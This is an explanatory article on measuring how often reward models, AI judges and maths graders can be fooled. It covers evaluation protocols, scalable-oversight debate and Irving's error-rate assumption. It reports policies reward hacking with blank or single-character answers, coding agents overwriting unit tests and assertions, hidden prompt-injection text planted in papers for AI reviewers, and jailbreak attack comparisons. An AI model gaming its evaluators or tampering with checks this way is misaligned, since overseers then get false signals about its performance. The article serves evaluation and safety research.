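# How often reward models, AI judges and graders can be gamed on realistic inputs

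## Learned evaluators and how they are gamed

A learned evaluator is a trained model that reads an input (a task or question) and another AI system's response, then scores the response or decides whether to accept it. Developers rely on such models because a language model in training writes far more text than people could read. The practice is based on the idea that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that AI judges often agree with people more than 80% of the time. But whoever writes the response may choose one that the evaluator scores too highly.

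One kind of maths grader is a language model that receives a problem, the known correct answer and a response, and prints YES or NO to indicate whether the response is correct. Zhao and colleagues discovered a flaw in such a grader when one of their training runs collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the grader kept rewarding them. Further tests showed that a lone colon or a blank space could also get a YES on some problems.

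### What each kind of evaluator takes in and puts out

A reward model takes an input $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$, with no explanation. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which people see two responses to the same input and pick the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes as the typical choice, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gaps are meaningful, so nobody can tell from a score of 3.2 alone whether the response was good.

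An AI judge is a language model that follows written instructions for grading. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function of the samples under evaluation and a context, which may include the criteria, worked examples and a prompt template. The judge gives a single sample an absolute score, compares two samples, or ranks three or more. It may also write out its reasons.

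A verifier only decides whether a response is correct, usually by comparing it with a reference answer. Older verifiers are ordinary programs with hand-written rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular ones for mathematics and found that they almost never passed a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones. Such rules can fail to match "3 hours" with a reference answer of "180 minutes". Developers adopted model-based verifiers because they can recognise that the two are equal. The maths grader above is model-based, so it is more tolerant of unusual phrasing, but it can also accept blank spaces, which the hand-written rules reject.

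All of these can grade a finished response as a whole, whereas a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) contrasts it with the outcome reward model, which gives the entire attempt one score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the process reward as a sum of step scores. Scoring each step gives denser feedback, since a final mark does not show which line of a proof went wrong, but the book warns that process rewards are easier to hack if designers specify them badly. If a step that merely restates the problem earns a small positive score, for instance, adding more such steps raises the total.

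### Where developers and institutions use them

Evaluators have their greatest effect in reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a batch of inputs. The evaluator scores them, and a response's correctness affects training only if it affects this score. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the cycle repeats.

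Much of the recent work on maths graders uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy writes a group of responses, 64 in that paper's own training run, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from a response. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a hard mathematics problem, seven of them failed attempts and one a blank space, and the grader prints YES only for the blank. With a reward of 1 for YES and 0 for NO, the blank gets an advantage of about +2.5 and each failed attempt about −0.35, so training favours the blank. If six of the seven attempts had been correct and also received a YES, the blank and each correct attempt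 would have had an advantage of only about +0.35. If the grader had printed NO for all eight, the rewards would have been equal and the group would have provided no training signal.

In best-of-n selection, which needs no training, a model writes n responses to one input, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a larger n raises the chance of finding a strong response, but also of finding one that exploits the reward model's errors. Suppose that on some problem the reward model gives its top score to a blank response, and that the model writing the responses produces a blank once in a thousand tries. A blank then appears in about 0.4% of sets of 4 responses and about 63% of sets of 1,000, and it is selected whenever it appears. In experiments, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows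 performance rising and then falling as n grows.

Benchmarks also use learned evaluators to rank models. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and uses GPT-4o with the SimpleQA template to provide the reward when training on factual questions. The researchers caution that a weaker judge may accept wrong responses that are excessively long. When the same grader is used for training and testing, a policy that learned such an exploit in training would also score higher on the test.

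In peer review, human authors stand to gain from gaming AI reviewers. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), the AAAI 2026 conference supplied AI-written reviews alongside human ones, and a detector labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews at another conference, ICLR 2026, as AI-generated. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a July 2025 audit that found 18 preprints with hidden text asking an AI reviewer for a favourable assessment. Conferences forbid such hidden instructions, but they do not forbid polishing the writing. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, AI reviewers gave them higher scores.

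### Mistakes, mistakes on demand and learned exploitation

Suppose a policy works through a problem without gaming the grader and answers 0.35, and the grader marks it correct although the right answer is 0.36. Testing the grader on a few thousand typical responses gives a fair idea of how often ordinary mistakes like this happen.

The blank space is different because anyone who knows about it can cause the error deliberately by submitting one. A test on typical responses would rarely catch this error, since typical responses are not blank. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) checked 174,760 responses from a small language model for 14 families of patterns known to fool graders, including lone symbols and gibberish, and found 19 matches. Even if a grader always accepted all of these patterns, its measured accuracy on a sample like this would barely change.

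A policy may never learn to exploit a flaw in its evaluator, even one that people can exploit by hand. To learn the exploit, the policy has to produce the right pattern at least occasionally and be rewarded often enough for training to amplify it. Huang and colleagues saw this happen with a verifier they had fine-tuned, which was more accurate on ordinary test responses than the model they started from. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's verdicts on the same responses. Most of the exploits were either a single character such as "{" or long stretches of meaningless text. The original model also accepted many such patterns when the researchers tried them by hand, but no policy in their training runs exploited it. They suspect that their policies were too weak to do so.

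Blank answers also appeared in an actual training run in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), where the policy produced empty strings from step 169 onward and the judge approved them. Of the 216 wrong responses that the judge accepted over 500 steps, 200 were empty. To distinguish exploitation from a judge's ordinary errors, Lyu and colleagues count a pattern as exploited only if the rate of wrong but accepted responses with that pattern is at least five percentage points above its starting level at two consecutive checks.

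Researchers call the learned version reward hacking, though the formal definition is wider. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe it as optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward and getting poor performance by the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks the first higher and the true reward ranks the second higher. For the maths grader, the proxy is the share of YES verdicts and the true reward is the share of correct answers. Suppose one policy honestly solves half the problems, and another submits a blank answer to every problem and passes on 60%. The proxy ranks the second policy higher, although it has solved nothing. The definition requires only that such a pair exists, whether or not training would ever move from one policy to the other.

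A later definition, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), adds that the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy, and that optimisation then breaks this correlation. The definition fits learned evaluators well, because a grader that was useless on ordinary responses would not be used in training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to best-of-n and similar methods, where selecting harder beyond some point keeps raising the proxy score but lowers the true reward.

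Models can also cheat by tampering with the code around an evaluation, without fooling a learned evaluator. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists coding agents that overwrote unit tests, deleted assertions or altered the scoring function. Using a blank space to fool a grader is different because it leaves the grader's code and weights unchanged and exploits only its judgment of the text.

The research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats a reward model as a distillation of human judgment, and so as a proxy that is "inherently imperfect and can be gamed". AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* names two sources of error. Labelling errors occur because human raters have limits and pass some bad work. Generalisation errors occur when the model misjudges responses unlike those it learned from. Accepting the blank space seems to be a generalisation error, since no competent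 rater would mark it correct. Accepting a polished proof with a subtle gap may be a labelling error, in which case even the person checking the evaluator may be unsure which verdicts were wrong.

The older term "adversarial example" comes from work on image classifiers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues use it in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) for any input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, defines it more narrowly, as a modified sample that induces the error. Goodfellow observes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that if an example had to succeed to count, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Under the broader definition, a deliberately blank answer is an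 adversarial example on every problem, including those where the grader catches it, so researchers can measure how often it works. An adversarial example under this definition also doesn't have to resemble a correct answer with a few characters changed.

### Two questions about the same grader

A single problem on which a maths grader passes a blank answer shows that it can be fooled, and the same is very likely true of learned evaluators in general. Skalse and colleagues proved a result in that direction. If every possible randomised policy is allowed, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. But knowing that two graders can both be fooled does little to help anyone choose between them, because they can be fooled at very different rates. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned verifier from Huang's experiments accepts a lone "{" on 63% of 471 maths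 problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from accepts it on 13%.

To measure how often a grader can be fooled, we have to specify the inputs it will meet and count those on which a bad response passes. The choice of inputs matters. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, one purpose-built verifier passed a blank space on 26.7% of a mixed set of factual and commonsense questions and on 66.8% of a set of high-school maths problems. The choice of bad response matters too, because a blank may fail on a problem where a colon would have passed. The gameable share should therefore be the share of inputs on which the grader passes at least one of the bad responses that a stated search can find.

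A developer choosing an evaluator for reinforcement learning needs this second answer. A policy that sends "{" to every problem earns an average reward equal to the share of problems on which "{" passes. If the policy could honestly solve one problem in six, sending "{" would earn nearly four times as much reward as honest work under the grader that passes it on 63% of problems, and slightly less under the one that passes it on 13%. (GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so even the better grader will reward "{" over failed attempts wherever it passes "{".) People who run benchmarks need the number too. If blank answers pass on 5% of the questions, they alone could explain a 2-point lead between two models, but not a 20-point lead. Conference organisers would want to know how many submissions could gain from a cosmetic rewrite before they let an AI reviewer's score count towards acceptance.

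The first answer is enough for someone who cannot tolerate even one failure, for instance when an attacker chooses both the problem and the response and can exploit the same weakness every time.

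## Defining the share of inputs on which an evaluator can be gamed

The gameable share is the probability that a randomly drawn input has at least one bad response that the evaluator scores as good. In symbols:

$$G = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\text{there is a } y \in A(x) \text{ with } g(x,y) = 0 \text{ and } s(x,y) \ge t\big]$$

$D$ is the distribution of inputs, such as the maths problems in a training run, and $x$ is one input. $A(x)$ is the set of responses that the gaming party may submit. The gold label $g(x,y)$ is 1 if response $y$ is good and 0 if it is bad. The evaluator gives the response a score $s(x,y)$, and the response passes if its score is at least the threshold $t$. For a grader that prints YES or NO, the score is 1 or 0 and the threshold is 1.

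If $A(x)$ contains three strings, a tester can submit all three on every input and count the inputs on which at least one passes. If it contains every text of up to 1,000 words, nobody can try them all, so the tester runs a search and counts the inputs on which it succeeds. A successful search proves that the input is gameable, but a failed search may have missed a string that works, so the measured share is a lower bound on the share of tested inputs that some string in $A(x)$ would game. It means little unless the tester also describes the search. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) makes a similar distinction for classifiers, between inputs that have no adversarial example and inputs on which a particular attack found none.

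The score $s$ includes any processing between the model's raw output and the number that its user acts on. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, took correct solutions to grade-school maths problems and searched for edits that made the answer wrong but raised the score. On their main target, a process reward model, the search found 44 such edits when they averaged the step scores, but only one when they used the lowest step score. Most of the successful edits padded the wrong solution with fluent extra steps. Adding four steps that average 0.9 to four that average 0.7 raises the mean to 0.8, but no added step can raise the minimum. The same model's gameable share can therefore differ considerably depending on how its user combines the step scores.

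### Several rates from one table

Suppose a tester submits four bad responses to a grader for each of five maths problems. Three are fixed strings, and the fourth is a plausible wrong answer written for that problem.

| Problem | Blank space | Colon | "Solution" | Tailored wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YES | YES | NO | YES |
| 2 | NO | NO | YES | NO |
| 3 | NO | NO | NO | YES |
| 4 | NO | NO | NO | YES |
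| 5 | NO | NO | NO | NO |

The blank space passes on one problem in five, so its false-positive rate is 20%. At least one of the three fixed strings passes on problems 1 and 2, or 40% of the problems. The tailored answer passes on 60%. A policy that picked one of the four responses at random would get an undeserved YES 30% of the time, because 6 of the 20 cells are YES. If an attacker can use any of the four, the gameable share is 80%, because at least one response passes on every problem except problem 5. A study could call any of these percentages an attack success rate.

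No fixed text passes on most problems, but on most problems a response tailored to that problem does. "Some string fools the grader on most inputs" is therefore a much stronger claim than "on most inputs, some string fools the grader". The formula expresses the weaker claim, because it lets the response depend on the input. That suits a policy in training, which reads the problem before it answers. The stronger claim is relevant to someone who must choose one string in advance, for instance to paste the same hidden sentence into every paper they submit.

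The false-positive rates of individual strings give only a lower and an upper bound on the share of inputs on which at least one string works. The share is at least the highest single rate and at most the sum of the rates, or 100% if the sum is larger. For the three fixed strings above, the bounds are 20% and 60%. Zhao and colleagues give separate rates for ten strings. On their mixed set of factual and commonsense questions, the best string against GPT-4o passes 28.9% of the time and the ten rates add up to more than 100%, so the share could be anything from 28.9% to 100%. For Claude 4, the bounds are 4.1% and about 7%. Calculating the exact share requires the verdict for each string on each problem, which researchers can easily save while running the test.

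The average chance of an undeserved success is a different kind of quantity, because it depends on how often a policy $\pi$ writes each response:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\Pr_{y \sim \pi(x)}\big(g(x,y) = 0 \text{ and } s(x,y) \ge t\big)\Big]$$

If a policy answered correctly 90% of the time and spread the remaining 10% evenly over the four bad responses, this average would fall from 30% to 3%, but the gameable share would still be 80%.

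The share can also change while the average stays the same when the policy is the only source of responses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show this with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with harmful requests. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests at various sampling settings, including temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The average chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success among the 49 responses rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

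### What a reported share has to specify

Anyone who reports a gameable share has to choose the distribution of inputs, the allowed responses, the search budget, the threshold and the denominator. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same underlying quantity, and changing any of these choices changes the quantity. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of model evaluation and safety and avoided comparing numbers across papers whose protocols differed in this way.

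The distribution is the hardest of these to choose, since nobody knows exactly which inputs an evaluator will receive. The allowed responses should be those that can reach the evaluator. If a developer's software discards empty responses before grading, the blank space does not belong in $A(x)$. Enlarging the set can raise the share but cannot lower it. In the table, the share is 40% with the fixed strings alone and 80% with the tailored answers as well.

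A larger search budget also raises the measured share, and unequal budgets can make one attack look better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the second had one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares an attack that rewrites requests with one that wraps them in a science-fiction story. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points under the original settings. After the researchers limited both attacks to five responses and cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, it trailed by 50 points.

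The gold label needs equal care. In the same study, attacks that translated requests into languages such as Zulu succeeded 96.0% of the time when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. Under a stricter evaluator, which also checked whether the response was specific and convincing, the figure was 2.7%. For one of the target models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. A careless gold label could mislead a study of graders just as badly. If it marked every answer that showed no working as bad, a grader that rightly accepted a bare "180 minutes" would be counted as fooled.

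The denominator of this share may be all inputs or only those that the evaluator judged correctly before the attack. Suppose a judge sees one ordinary bad response to each of 100 inputs and wrongly accepts 20. After someone rewrites all 100 responses to game the judge, it accepts 44, including the original 20. The attack succeeded on 24 of the 80 inputs that the judge first got right, or 30%, but the judge now accepts a bad response on 44% of all inputs. *Get Global Guarantees* lists both conventions for classifiers. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the narrower one, measuring the drop in a reward model's win rate relative to the pairs that the model ranked correctly before the researchers altered a response.

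The narrower denominator isolates the effect of the attack, but it can make a bad evaluator look better than it is. If a judge already accepts 90 of the 100 ordinary bad responses, and the attack adds only 2 of the remaining 10, the success rate is 20%. That looks better than 30%, although this judge accepts a bad response on 92 of the 100 inputs. A policy in training gets reward from the evaluator's ordinary mistakes as well as from induced ones, so the denominator should be all inputs when choosing an evaluator for training.

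Shihab and Afrin restrict the denominator differently, by starting only from correct solutions. In their first run this excluded 13 of 80 solutions, probably from the harder problems, where a policy has most to gain by gaming. The unit of counting also matters. In their larger run, several edits could work on the same problem, so the 44 successful edits came from only about 18 of 107 problems, a rate of 16.8% per problem.

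### Reward models without a natural threshold

A YES-or-NO grader has a built-in threshold. For a judge that scores from 1 to 10, the threshold depends on how the scores are used. If a developer keeps only responses that score at least 7, then $t = 7$. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no such threshold. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) has to constrain the scores to sum to zero to fix the scale's zero point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that getting a calibrated probability from such a model requires a separate calibration step.

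A single cut-off for all inputs would be arbitrary even after that constraint. Training compares only responses to the same input, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one question would not change any comparison. A cut-off of 3 might then pass every response to that question and none to another.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a separate threshold $T(x)$ for each input, equal to the average score the reward model gives to an ordinary model's responses to that input. Adding 5 to every score also adds 5 to $T(x)$, so the same responses pass.

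The researchers evaluate attacks by two criteria. By the standard criterion, an attack succeeds if the reward model ranks one response above another and the gold label ranks them the other way round. In their synthetic tests, the gold label came from a second, larger reward model, and two similar responses could meet this criterion by chance. The strict criterion therefore requires the response to score above the ordinary average on the reward model under test and more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average on the gold model. On 128 test prompts, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms succeeded on 18.8% by the standard criterion and on none by the strict one. A policy that the researchers trained to fool the reward model succeeded on 100% by both criteria.

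The average ordinary score is a sensible default threshold, but other uses imply different ones. In best-of-n selection, a bad response does harm only if it outscores all the other candidates, so the threshold is the highest score among them. In GRPO, training favours any response that scores above its group's mean, so the threshold is that mean, which is much lower.

### Pairwise judges and unstable verdicts

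A judge that compares two responses has been gamed when it prefers the one that the gold label ranks lower. The share of inputs on which this happens also depends on what the bad response is compared with, since it may beat a mediocre answer and lose to an excellent one.

The measured share also depends on how a study handles the order in which responses are presented. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares a deliberately poor answer with a reference answer in both orders and counts each win for the poor answer as half an input. Under this rule, any poor answer would succeed 50% of the time against a judge that always picks the first response. The figure would be 0% if the poor answer had to win in both orders and 100% if it had to win in only one. The study's strongest attack, which combined several manipulative text templates, won 51.06% of pairwise comparisons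 on translation tasks. Interpreting that result requires knowing how often the same poor answers won without the attack.

Repeating a comparison in the same order will not expose position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested AI judges for both consistency and position bias, which they define as the distance between 50% and the rate at which the first response wins. Two judges agreed with themselves more than 95% of the time yet had position biases of 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points. The least biased judge had a bias of 0.2 points.

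Other judges change their verdicts when given identical text again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two judges flipped their pairwise verdicts about 14% of the time at temperature 1, and that one of them flipped 56% of the time on a reasoning task. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times at temperature zero and found flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7%. On one benchmark, the main judge flipped 4.9% of the time overall and about 40% of the time on comparisons where its verdict ever changed, which implies that roughly one comparison in eight was unstable.

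When a judge's verdicts vary between runs, each response has a probability of passing, and a search that keeps any success will count lucky passes as gaming. Suppose a judge accepts any hopeless response in one run out of 20. If a tester tries 20 hopeless responses on each input, at least one will pass on about 64% of inputs. The tester can correct for this by running the judge again on the response that the search found. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for leaderboards, and five would work well here too, because a response with a 5% chance of passing will pass three or more of five fresh runs only about 0.1% of the time.

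However, requiring a majority of passes can hide a weakness. A bad response that passes in 30% of runs would fail the test on most inputs, but it would still earn an average reward of 0.3, which may be more than honest work earns on hard problems. If the evaluator will be used for training, a tester should report the average pass rate of the responses found as well as the share that win a majority.

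### How often and by how much

Suppose two reward models score responses from 0 to 1, and a tester searches 100 inputs for cases where each model scores a bad response above a good one. The search succeeds on 90 inputs for the first model, always by a margin of 0.01, and on one input for the second, by a margin of 0.9. If any margin counts, the gameable shares are 90% and 1%. If only margins above 0.1 count, they are 0% and 1%, so the ranking reverses. The average margin over all 100 inputs is 0.009 for both models, so it doesn't distinguish them.

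Shihab and Afrin found a milder version of this contrast in real process reward models. Against one model, their search found hundreds of edits that raised the score of a wrong solution, but never by more than 0.005. Against the model with 44 successful edits, the largest gain was 0.294. That second model's share was 16.8% when they counted any gain, 8.4% for gains above 0.05, and 2.8% for gains above 0.2. Reporting the share for several minimum gains is more useful than reporting it for one, because readers can look up the margin that matters for their own use.

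One AI judge can also be gamed more often than another while its scores rise by less. Li and colleagues found that, averaged over seven attacks, GPT-5 gave a higher score than the change in quality warranted in 82.82% of cases, compared with 62.26% for JudgeLM-13B, a model fine-tuned for judging. But the average unwarranted gain, on a scale of 0 to 1, was smaller for GPT-5 (0.118) than for JudgeLM-13B (0.170).

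A low share does not guarantee that the remaining failures are mild. Shihab and Afrin built an artificial grid of 576 types of attack with known severities and repaired the ones their search found. With 96% of the grid repaired, the worst remaining attack still had 62% of the original maximum severity.

Small margins can also do harm, depending on how the scores are used. In best-of-n selection, a gain of 0.01 rarely changes the winner if good candidates typically differ by 0.05. But GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If seven responses score 0.50 and a bad one scores 0.51, the bad one gets the same advantage as if it had scored 1 and the others 0.

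## Choosing test inputs when the real distribution is unknown

A tester can measure a gameable share without knowing the input distribution. Suppose a developer draws $n$ problems at random from everything a maths grader receives, and searches each one for a bad response that passes. Each search succeeds with probability $G$, the gameable share, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution that depends only on $n$ and $G$. If the true share is 10%, the share found in a random sample of 1,000 problems will usually be within one or two percentage points of it. That holds whether the grader sees only algebra or every school subject, and whether it handles ten thousand problems or ten billion.

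A sample with no successful attacks also puts an upper limit on the true success rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that zero successes in 520 independent trials put the true rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. Kaur's trials are harmful requests to a chat model, but the same calculation applies to a grader.

The hard part is getting a random sample of the right inputs. Kaur points out that finding no failures on one distribution puts no limit on the failure rate under another, unless some further assumption links the two. If a grader can be gamed on every geometry problem and on nothing else, a test set without geometry will show it can be gamed on 0% of inputs, even though the share is 100% in a training run on geometry alone.

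### Where test inputs can come from

Test inputs are easiest to choose for reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems, because the developer has the full list of training prompts and can sample from it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that the reward model scores only responses to these prompts during training, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other prompts may be misleading. For the same reason, the share of training prompts on which the reward model can be gamed applies only to that run. A developer who later uses the reward model to pick the best of several answers for customers needs a new sample of prompts.

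Testing a reward model on prompts from its own training data may make it look better than it is. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), policies ended up significantly worse when their training prompts differed from the reward model's, and such a test would miss this kind of weakness.

For an evaluator that scores live traffic, the nearest thing to a random sample is a log of recent inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to test how well logs predict what happens after a release. The researchers cut logged conversations off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and used graders to count misbehaviour in the replies. Across 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates, the correlation on a log scale was 0.91. The study measured misbehaviour by chat models,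 but the method can be applied to evaluators by keeping the logged input and replacing the response with whatever the search finds.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a forecast that was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned the model's habit of using the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the real product. With a perfect test environment, using conversations from the previous model would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category, which is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on slightly old logs. But nobody was steering the drift between the two ChatGPT releases, and an agent that benefits from an evaluator's mistakes could move the inputs much further.

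Logs are also incomplete. The OpenAI sample excluded business and API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed the company to use their data. If a log is missing a fifth of an evaluator's inputs and 5% of the logged inputs have some property, the overall share with that property could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. Older logs may be less representative of current inputs. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive deployments, although changes to system prompts during the same period complicate the comparison. They suggest sampling the most recent traffic.

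Outside researchers rarely have logs, so they may use public conversations such as WildChat, a set of chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat in place of recent logs, the average error in their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more, which is somewhat better than guessing. WildChat would probably work less well for testing a specialised grader, such as one for competition mathematics, because few people ask a free chatbot that kind of question.

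Benchmark prompts are more convenient than real queries but usually less representative. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries from another public set, LMSYS-Chat-1M. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. However, ordinary users' queries are only part of what a deployed model receives, and Kaur allows that the benchmarks might be close to real attacks. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), a classifier labeled only 14.8% of benchmark prompts as resembling deployment. Rewriting the prompts to seem more realistic raised this to only 26.4%.

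Benchmarks often contain many variations on one template, and these carry less information than the same number of independent prompts. If each template yields 25 prompts and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's formula implies that the benchmark is as informative as a set of independent prompts about 29% of its size.

Some test sets consist of inputs that caused trouble before. OpenAI, for example, keeps a set of challenging prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases where the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next. The challenging prompts predicted the direction of change in 7 cases, and ordinary logged conversations did so in 12. Problems that fooled last year's grader can reveal weaknesses in this year's, but the percentage of them that fool the new grader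 is a poor guide to how often ordinary problems would.

Finally, a language model can write the inputs. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares the behaviour of real WildChat users with that of 24 simulated users given the same goals. On coding tasks, the divergence between real users and the best simulator was 0.246, compared with 0.028 between two groups of real users. The simulators missed some behaviours that were common among real users and showed others that were rare. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a similar gap on a 0-to-100 realism index, where the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0 and human participants scored 92.7.

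Synthetic inputs may be better for ranking systems than for estimating rates. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real customers of four versions of a support agent at the bank Nubank. The simulated customers wrote far too much. Customers used at most 50 words in 89.0% of real conversations, but in only 22.4% of simulated ones. The simulation still identified the best and worst versions correctly, and its failure scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones. This is weak evidence with only four versions, since four unrelated pairs of scores would correlate at least that strongly about one time in eight. The simulated rates were also inaccurate. For example, one version had a failure score of 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in production.

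### Irving's ε-fraction

All of these sources are meant to imitate inputs that arrive without regard to the evaluator's weaknesses. Inputs are unlikely to arrive this way in debate, a proposed method of supervising AI systems in which two AI debaters argue opposite sides and a human answers the smaller questions their dispute depends on. The debaters are competing to win, and they influence which questions reach the human.

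Geoffrey Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers what one could reasonably assume about the human in this setting. Assuming no errors would be unrealistic. Assuming random errors would be too generous, because people are reliably wrong about some things. Irving's candidate is that the human $H$ is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and that nobody knows which ones:

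$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[H(x) \text{ is wrong}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution of questions. Irving sketches debate rules meant to give safe answers whenever this assumption holds. The left-hand side closely resembles a gameable share, with a human in place of the learned evaluator, and it is also incomplete until someone specifies $\mu$.

Irving describes two candidate distributions, a natural one, such as the questions people normally receive, and the induced one, which consists of the questions that reach the human once training has made the debaters good at winning. The two can be very different. Suppose a judge of mathematical arguments makes mistakes only on steps that rearrange infinite series, which are 0.1% of the steps in ordinary proofs. A debater defending a false theorem wins if the dispute ends on one of these steps and loses otherwise. Training rewards the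 wins, so eventually most disputes might be about infinite series. The judge would then be wrong about most of the disputes it sees, even though its accuracy on ordinary proofs hasn't changed.

This can happen even if the debater doesn't understand the judge's weakness, because rewarding whatever wins is enough. A debater that does understand the weakness could target it directly. UK AISI's alignment agenda makes this point about guarantees that hold in all but an ε-fraction of cases. Standard learning theory treats the failures as randomly scattered over the data, but in the worst case for safety, a capable model controls where they occur.

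The induced distribution has a practical advantage: developers can observe it by running the trained debaters and recording the questions that come up. The natural distribution may stay unknown because nobody has a list of the questions that people normally receive. But knowing the distribution does not establish the error rate, and Irving stresses that the limit of ε remains an assumption in both cases.

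The recorded questions are also specific to one set of trained agents and one judge. If the developer corrects the judge's errors about infinite series and resumes training, the debaters may move on to another weakness, and the developer has to record and measure again. Continually updating the judge on current questions reduces the mismatch. But UK AISI's *Learning Theory* points out that this online training bounds only the average error, so individual errors can still occur. It describes keeping the error rate at ε after deployment as an open problem. Later theoretical work, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), counts the wrong answers among the queries a computation actually makes, which is closer to the induced distribution.

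Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could check ε by experiment, since many of the questions people would want to settle this way have no true answers to compare with the human's. Dai also worried that the errors might all fall on the questions relevant to one dispute. Those could be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so an adversary allowed only a small rate of errors could still make the answers to all of them wrong.

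Irving replied to the first point with two suggestions. Sometimes a larger team with more expertise and time can produce more accurate answers, and comparing these with the ordinary judge's answers gives some idea of ε, provided that $\mu$ is known, which Irving concedes is hard. Otherwise, developers could set ε by raising the fraction of errors that the debate tolerates until the system stops making progress on its task, then lowering it slightly. Irving says that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that the method can tolerate while remaining useful, but the judge's actual error rate could still be higher.

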